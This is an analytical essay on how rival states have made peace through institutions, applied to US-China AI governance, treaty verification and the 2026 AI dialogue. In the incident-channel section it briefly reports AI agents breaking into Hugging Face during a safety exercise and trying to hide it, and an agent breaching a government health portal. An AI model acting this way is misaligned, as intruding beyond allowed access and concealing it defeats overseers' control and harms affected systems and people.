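France and West Germany are the usual example of rivals who made peace through an institution. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing their coal and steel production under a common authority, so that war between them would become "materially impossible". In April 1951 the two countries and four others signed a treaty to do this.

The shock had come well before that, when Germany lost the war. Foreign troops occupied the country, and its western half had no army. In 1950, French leaders worried less about a German attack than about what would happen once West Germany recovered. The Western allies still limited its steel production to about 11 million tons a year, but the United States wanted German industry to grow as the Cold War intensified, and France could not expect the limit to last.

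This was a commitment problem, because West Germany could promise restraint while it was weak but might have less reason to keep that promise later. The common authority gave France a continuing say over German coal and steel. West Germany accepted a limit on its freedom but gained standing, because the new rules applied equally to France, whereas the old controls had applied only to the defeated country.

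Mutual trust took longer. In August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected a common European army, partly because many members did not want to see German soldiers again. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, after promising not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The main territorial dispute, over the coal-rich Saar region, was still unresolved. Saar voters rejected a plan for European supervision in October 1955, and the region joined West Germany in 1957. Colaresi and colleagues stop counting France and Germany as rivals after 1955, so the coal and steel treaty came after the shock but about four years before the rivalry ended.

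In 1926 Germany joined the League of Nations, and French and German steelmakers joined an international cartel that set production quotas. Germany still conquered France in 1940. The cartel was much weaker than the coal and steel authority created by the 1951 treaty, but the larger difference may be that after 1945 American troops stayed in Europe and West Germany remained a democracy. Those two conditions would probably have made another war unlikely even without the treaty.

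### Two nuclear programmes

Argentina and Brazil offer a closer parallel to a technology race. In the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought discriminated against states without nuclear weapons. Argentina was ahead, but in 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with the technology to make their fuel. Each had reason to fear that the other might build a bomb.

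Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve because they settled a dispute over the Paraná River. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam upstream of a site where Argentina planned its own dam, and the three countries reached a settlement in October 1979. In May 1980, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. The settlement came before any shock, and both countries were still under military rule, so democracy can't explain why relations began to improve.

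Shocks then sped up the process. Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, both countries fell into a debt crisis, and elected or civilian presidents replaced the generals in 1983 and 1985. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Its president had privately told Brazil's president beforehand. Brazil had come second, but it did not threaten Argentina or break off cooperation. Brazil's president, José Sarney, likewise told Argentina in advance when Brazil announced its own success in 1987. He had already visited the Argentine enrichment plant by then, and Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, visited a Brazilian one in 1988.

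Argentina and Brazil created a formal institution only in 1991, a joint agency to account for their nuclear materials. Its inspectors from each country check sites in the other. The agency can't have caused an improvement that had started twelve years earlier, and it was much easier to create because neither country had a bomb to give up. Equal inspection also let both governments accept controls without appearing to submit to the nuclear powers. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

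The agency may have helped most by making the new relationship less dependent on who was in office. It has continued its inspections through economic crises in both countries and through years when their presidents barely spoke to each other.

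## Shared arrangements for artificial intelligence

Argentina and Brazil both knew what they were competing to build, but the United States and China may not be trying to build the same thing. This affects what an agreement on AI could offer the side that falls behind.

### Whether there is a race to lose

American leaders have few doubts that AI is a race they should try to win. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI policy *Winning the Race* and made global dominance the goal. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

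Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes largely from the United States. Chinese policy puts more weight on getting AI into ordinary use. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, sets a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

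Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. The founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has described AGI as his aim. In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The public record therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the government's present priorities, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do after an American breakthrough. Beijing could take over the companies' work fairly quickly. Outsiders would also struggle to rule out a secret project, as Groves struggled to rule out a German one in 1944.

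The Trump administration has made American aims harder to interpret by using "superintelligence" to mean all AI, including products already on sale. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, according to *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026). A Chinese official could take that as a boast about chatbots or as a claim to be close to a decisive weapon.

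Whether either country can lose in a single moment depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one state is six months ahead. If both progress at a steady pace, the other reaches the same point six months later. The race is then open-ended, and a state can trail in it for decades. But if the leader's new system makes research ten times faster, the leader does five years' worth of work in those six months. The race then has something close to a finish line, although nobody would know exactly where it was until a state had crossed it.

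### What each government fears

Americans who want to win the AI race fear that a Chinese victory would make dictatorship permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and AI surveillance to detect and suppress all dissent. The coups and revolts that end most dictatorships would then be impossible.

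The Chinese government has reason to fear for its own survival. Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, hoped in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies would gain a decisive lead in AI, which might bring an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Xi Jinping told Communist Party officials in 2012 to learn from that collapse, which he blamed partly on wavering beliefs. A dominant United States might be able to threaten the party without invading China, by breaking into official communications, defeating the censors or helping the party's opponents organise.

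These fears make a settlement difficult because what protects one country threatens the other. An American lead large enough to rule out Chinese dominance would also threaten the Communist Party. China would probably value a promise of non-interference more than a share of the profits, but the United States could easily break such a promise once it was dominant. The United States fears what China might do with AI at home and abroad, but the party could hardly let foreigners regulate how it polices its own citizens.

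### Building one system together

The most radical proposal is a single developer that belongs to many countries. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a consortium that alone would be allowed to build advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work elsewhere, jointly fund the consortium and divide the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrower systems. Violations would be relatively easy to detect because any advanced project outside the consortium would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan applied the same principle to uranium mines.

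The word "fairly" leaves most of the terms still to be negotiated. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, looked to Intelsat for a more precise model. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members' votes depended on how much they invested. The American partner started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5% from other members. A later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%.

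Intelsat shows how a leading country can share control without giving it up at the start. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977, when it was a poor country with no satellite network to protect. A China with its own leading AI companies would have less reason to accept a junior share in a similar AI arrangement.

The voting rule determines how much protection the weaker rival gets. Suppose the United States has 40 votes in a joint project, China has 30 and other members have 30. If decisions need 65 votes, the United States can pass anything with the other members' support, while China and the other members together have only 60. If decisions need 75, neither rival can act without the other. This protects China from being outvoted, but it also lets either country block decisions, so a quarrel over Taiwan could stop the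 project.

A veto has little effect if one member can run the system without the others. The host country could send soldiers into the data centre, as a government could have seized an atomic plant under the 1946 plan. Unlike plutonium, an AI system can also be copied. A trained system is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the system. One safeguard is to encrypt the weights and split the key, so that the system works only when both states supply their part. Each state would still need to be sure that no engineer had already made an unencrypted copy.

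### Separate systems under shared limits

Companies and states would still develop AI, but an international agency would supervise them. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, accept audits and pass safety tests. The agency could also limit how a developer used its system.

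The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 member states that can report a violator to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can veto action there, so an AI agency built the same way could discipline other countries more easily than the two that matter most. Robert Trager and colleagues try to avoid this problem in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by proposing an international body that would certify whether each country enforces agreed standards on its own companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell AI chips to those countries. Governments used similar trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer, but excluding the United States or China from the AI trade would cost everyone else far more than those restrictions did.

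A negotiated slowdown would go further than supervision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, argued for one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that gives an example of the detail such a deal needs. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Owners would have to register any group of more than 16 advanced chips and let inspectors monitor it.

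The threshold of 16 chips is low because a cheat could otherwise spread the work over many small sites. An H100, the standard advanced chip of 2023, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 16 of them would take roughly five years to reach the limit, while 100,000 would take about seven hours.

For the trailing country, the appeal of a slowdown depends mainly on how far behind it would remain. If both sides stop at once, a twelve-month gap stays at twelve months, and the trailing government has agreed to remain second. It might prefer a pause that applies to the leader first and to itself only when it is close behind, but the leader would then give up a lead it had spent heavily to gain.

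MacAskill's 2026 proposal for a global convention would have governments reach such terms at a single large conference on how to handle very rapid AI progress, instead of negotiating one treaty at a time. The nearest precedent may be the San Francisco conference of 1945, where 50 countries finished the UN Charter in two months. The timing is difficult because many governments will doubt that they need a conference now, but once AI starts to speed up its own development, the leading state will know it is winning and have less reason to share. Governments could partly avoid this problem by agreeing now on who attends and on the voting rules, and meeting later.

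Shared safety research is the least demanding arrangement, because rivals would tell each other how to keep AI systems under control without having to limit anything. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. A safer Soviet arsenal was good for Americans too. Rivals would likewise benefit if each other's AI did not escape its developer's control, but a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it a better weapon. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on common safety procedures carries less of this risk than other work.

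| Proposal | Loss it mainly eases | Loss it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint developer | Standing and domestic: both countries share the credit | Military, if one member can seize or copy the system |
| International agency | Military: each side learns what the other is building | Standing: everyone can still see who leads |
| Negotiated slowdown | Military: the gap stops growing | Standing and domestic: the trailing government has agreed to stay behind |
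| Global convention | Standing: both rivals help write the rules | Military, until the rules take effect |
| Shared safety research | None directly, though it makes a shared accident less likely | All three |

### What inspectors would need to see

Every limit on AI depends on detecting violations in time, and the easiest things to detect are chips and buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, can supply. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. A group of 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and power records can reveal where it is.

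American export controls may make counting China's chips harder in the long run. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it may legally buy because it is trying to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to count chips inside Chinese factories.

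*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for, which counting them does not show. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the system it was training in a form its owner could not alter. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, collect the fingerprints and ask the developer for its training records. They would then repeat small parts of the training to see whether the records matched. If a company secretly diverted 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who sampled 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

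Inspectors would learn a company's methods from its training records, and those methods may be its most valuable secrets. They might discover secret state work, since the data centre that trains a chatbot may also be used to break foreign codes, plan military operations or, in China, look for dissidents. A list of the largest sites would help anyone planning to sabotage them. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, and it is probably worse for AI than for missiles because the same chips are used for civilian, military and police work.

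A sealed machine that both sides have examined could repeat the calculations and report only whether they stayed within the limit. Nobody has yet built one that two hostile governments trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor agreements and even make commitments binding. But both governments would have to trust that AI, and they would need it before they had agreed on how to build it safely.

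A cap on computing power also weakens with time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer working at the cap could achieve results that would have required eight times as much computing power at the start. The treaty would therefore have to lower the cap regularly or restrict research as well. Satellites can't detect new ideas, so enforcing limits on research would mean interviewing scientists and protecting those who report their employers. The Soviet government would not have tolerated that in 1947, and the Chinese government might not either.

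### Negotiating from a lead

Aschenbrenner doubts that evenly matched states could keep such an agreement, because each would be too tempted to break it and win the race. He wants the United States and its allies to gain a lead of perhaps two years first. They could use part of that lead to make their systems safe, then offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting the result.

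A simple calculation partly supports his view. Suppose both countries agree to stop, AI has made research four times faster, and inspectors need three months to discover a secret project. A country that cheats would gain a year of progress at today's pace. If it started two months behind, it would finish ten months ahead, but if it started two years behind, it would still be a year behind. A country with a two-year lead can therefore sign an agreement with poor inspection without much risk of being overtaken.

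The trailing country is in the opposite position. If the leader cheats, its lead grows from two years to three, and only the inspectors can prevent this. Better inspection helps both countries. If inspectors could discover a secret project in two weeks, a country that cheated would gain only about two months, so neither would need a large lead to feel safe.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that trying to gain such a lead would be self-defeating. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, but if China believes that too, it has strong reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it succeeds. Hurrying also makes the developers more likely to lose control of their system, and a government that did succeed would have power that no court or legislature could check. They see the race as a problem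 of trust, in which each country would rather cooperate if it could be sure the other would too. In the models of racing described earlier, this holds for some kinds of shortcut but not for others.

Their argument is weaker if superintelligence would bring a large advantage but not a decisive one. China might then accept losing, and the United States would still gain something by winning. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, address that case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that the benefits of winning are smaller and less certain than supporters claim, while racing substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. For instance, rivals might steal the technology, making the winner's lead brief. They conclude that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, is a realistic alternative.

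Aschenbrenner's case is more convincing about what the United States would sign than about what China would. The Soviet Union refused the American plan of 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and agreed to limit its missiles only after it had caught up in launchers.

The Trump administration has nevertheless adopted a version of his view. Bessent said in May that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead has given him room to approve talks (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that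 the talks are complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Confidence in its lead may make a country willing to talk, since talking risks little, but unwilling to accept a limit.

### What governments had agreed before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful because it ruled out a particularly dangerous form of automation, but neither country gave up anything it was known to want. The statement also had no means of verification, and one is hard to imagine because inspectors would have to examine the software in the other side's nuclear command posts.

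The United States and China supported each other's United Nations resolutions in 2024, an American one on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but does not tell governments what to do. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which leaves out most of what the two countries fear from each other. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against.

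China has proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal deals more with spreading access to AI and coordinating rules than with limiting the most advanced systems. In July 2026, according to The Daily Jagran, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing countries.

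China may be seeking status in a different field, by leading in sharing AI and writing rules for it. That is an inference about its motives, and there are simpler explanations, such as wanting to win customers. Either way, the United States is unlikely to follow rules that China writes, since Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### One dialogue with two names

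Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, mainly to keep powerful systems away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who handle trade, led the dialogue.

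During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own account. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times, calls the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue".

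The White House published its account of the same visit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that this account calls the meetings the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to convene by November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's English report doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

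The two names may have helped both leaders save face. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his name for the technology, while Chinese readers saw only the ordinary term and no sign that Xi had given way. This is an inference, because neither government has explained the difference. Trump may just like the phrase, and Chinese officials may have seen no reason to change their standard term. The experiment by Quek and Koo suggests that such an arrangement works less well if each public hears what the other government says, but few people are likely to care much about a name.

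Neither government's description of the agreement ranks the two countries, which avoids the mistake of the Washington naval ratio. American officials, however, have ranked them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

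### What an incident channel would have to carry

Using a different word for AI does little harm, but the two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call.

In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done, VOA reports. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid in a similar accident, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack.

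Calling a rival to say that an intrusion was an accident proves little, because an attacker would say the same. A warning sent before the rival notices the intrusion is more convincing, because it would spoil a deliberate attack. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 70% chance that a US intrusion is accidental. Suppose also that the United States would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. An early warning should then raise China's estimate to about 97%, and the lack of one should lower it to about 50%.

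A channel therefore makes a government's silence look suspicious, even when the government is silent only because a company hasn't told it anything. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

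Chinese negotiators seem to want similar details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that the negotiators had too little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It lists a shared way of grading risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and consequences for a side that fails to report. It also argues that other countries should have a say. American officials have said less about consequences. A penalty for not reporting would make the channel much more like a treaty than a hotline.

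### The meetings of November 2026

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released. He also mentioned the direct channel for incidents. The two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange is close to the more modest kind of shared safety research, since testing methods reveal less than the systems themselves.

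Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The timing may have made the offer of cooperation look less sincere in Beijing, though the two governments have kept chip controls and safety talks separate so far.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", but later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being. Under the second version, a drone could choose its own targets once a person had started the operation.

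The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That describes a proposal by Xi, not an agreement between the two leaders, and it doesn't mention military operations. If both governments accept Bessent's version, it extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. Otherwise, they may have agreed on less than he claimed.

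The Shenzhen summit did not replace the formal dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade negotiations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the round took place on the 27th or produced any agreement.

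Linking the dialogue to trade gives it regular meetings and senior negotiators, but a tariff dispute could then disrupt its work on AI safety. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen, the two presidents expected to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
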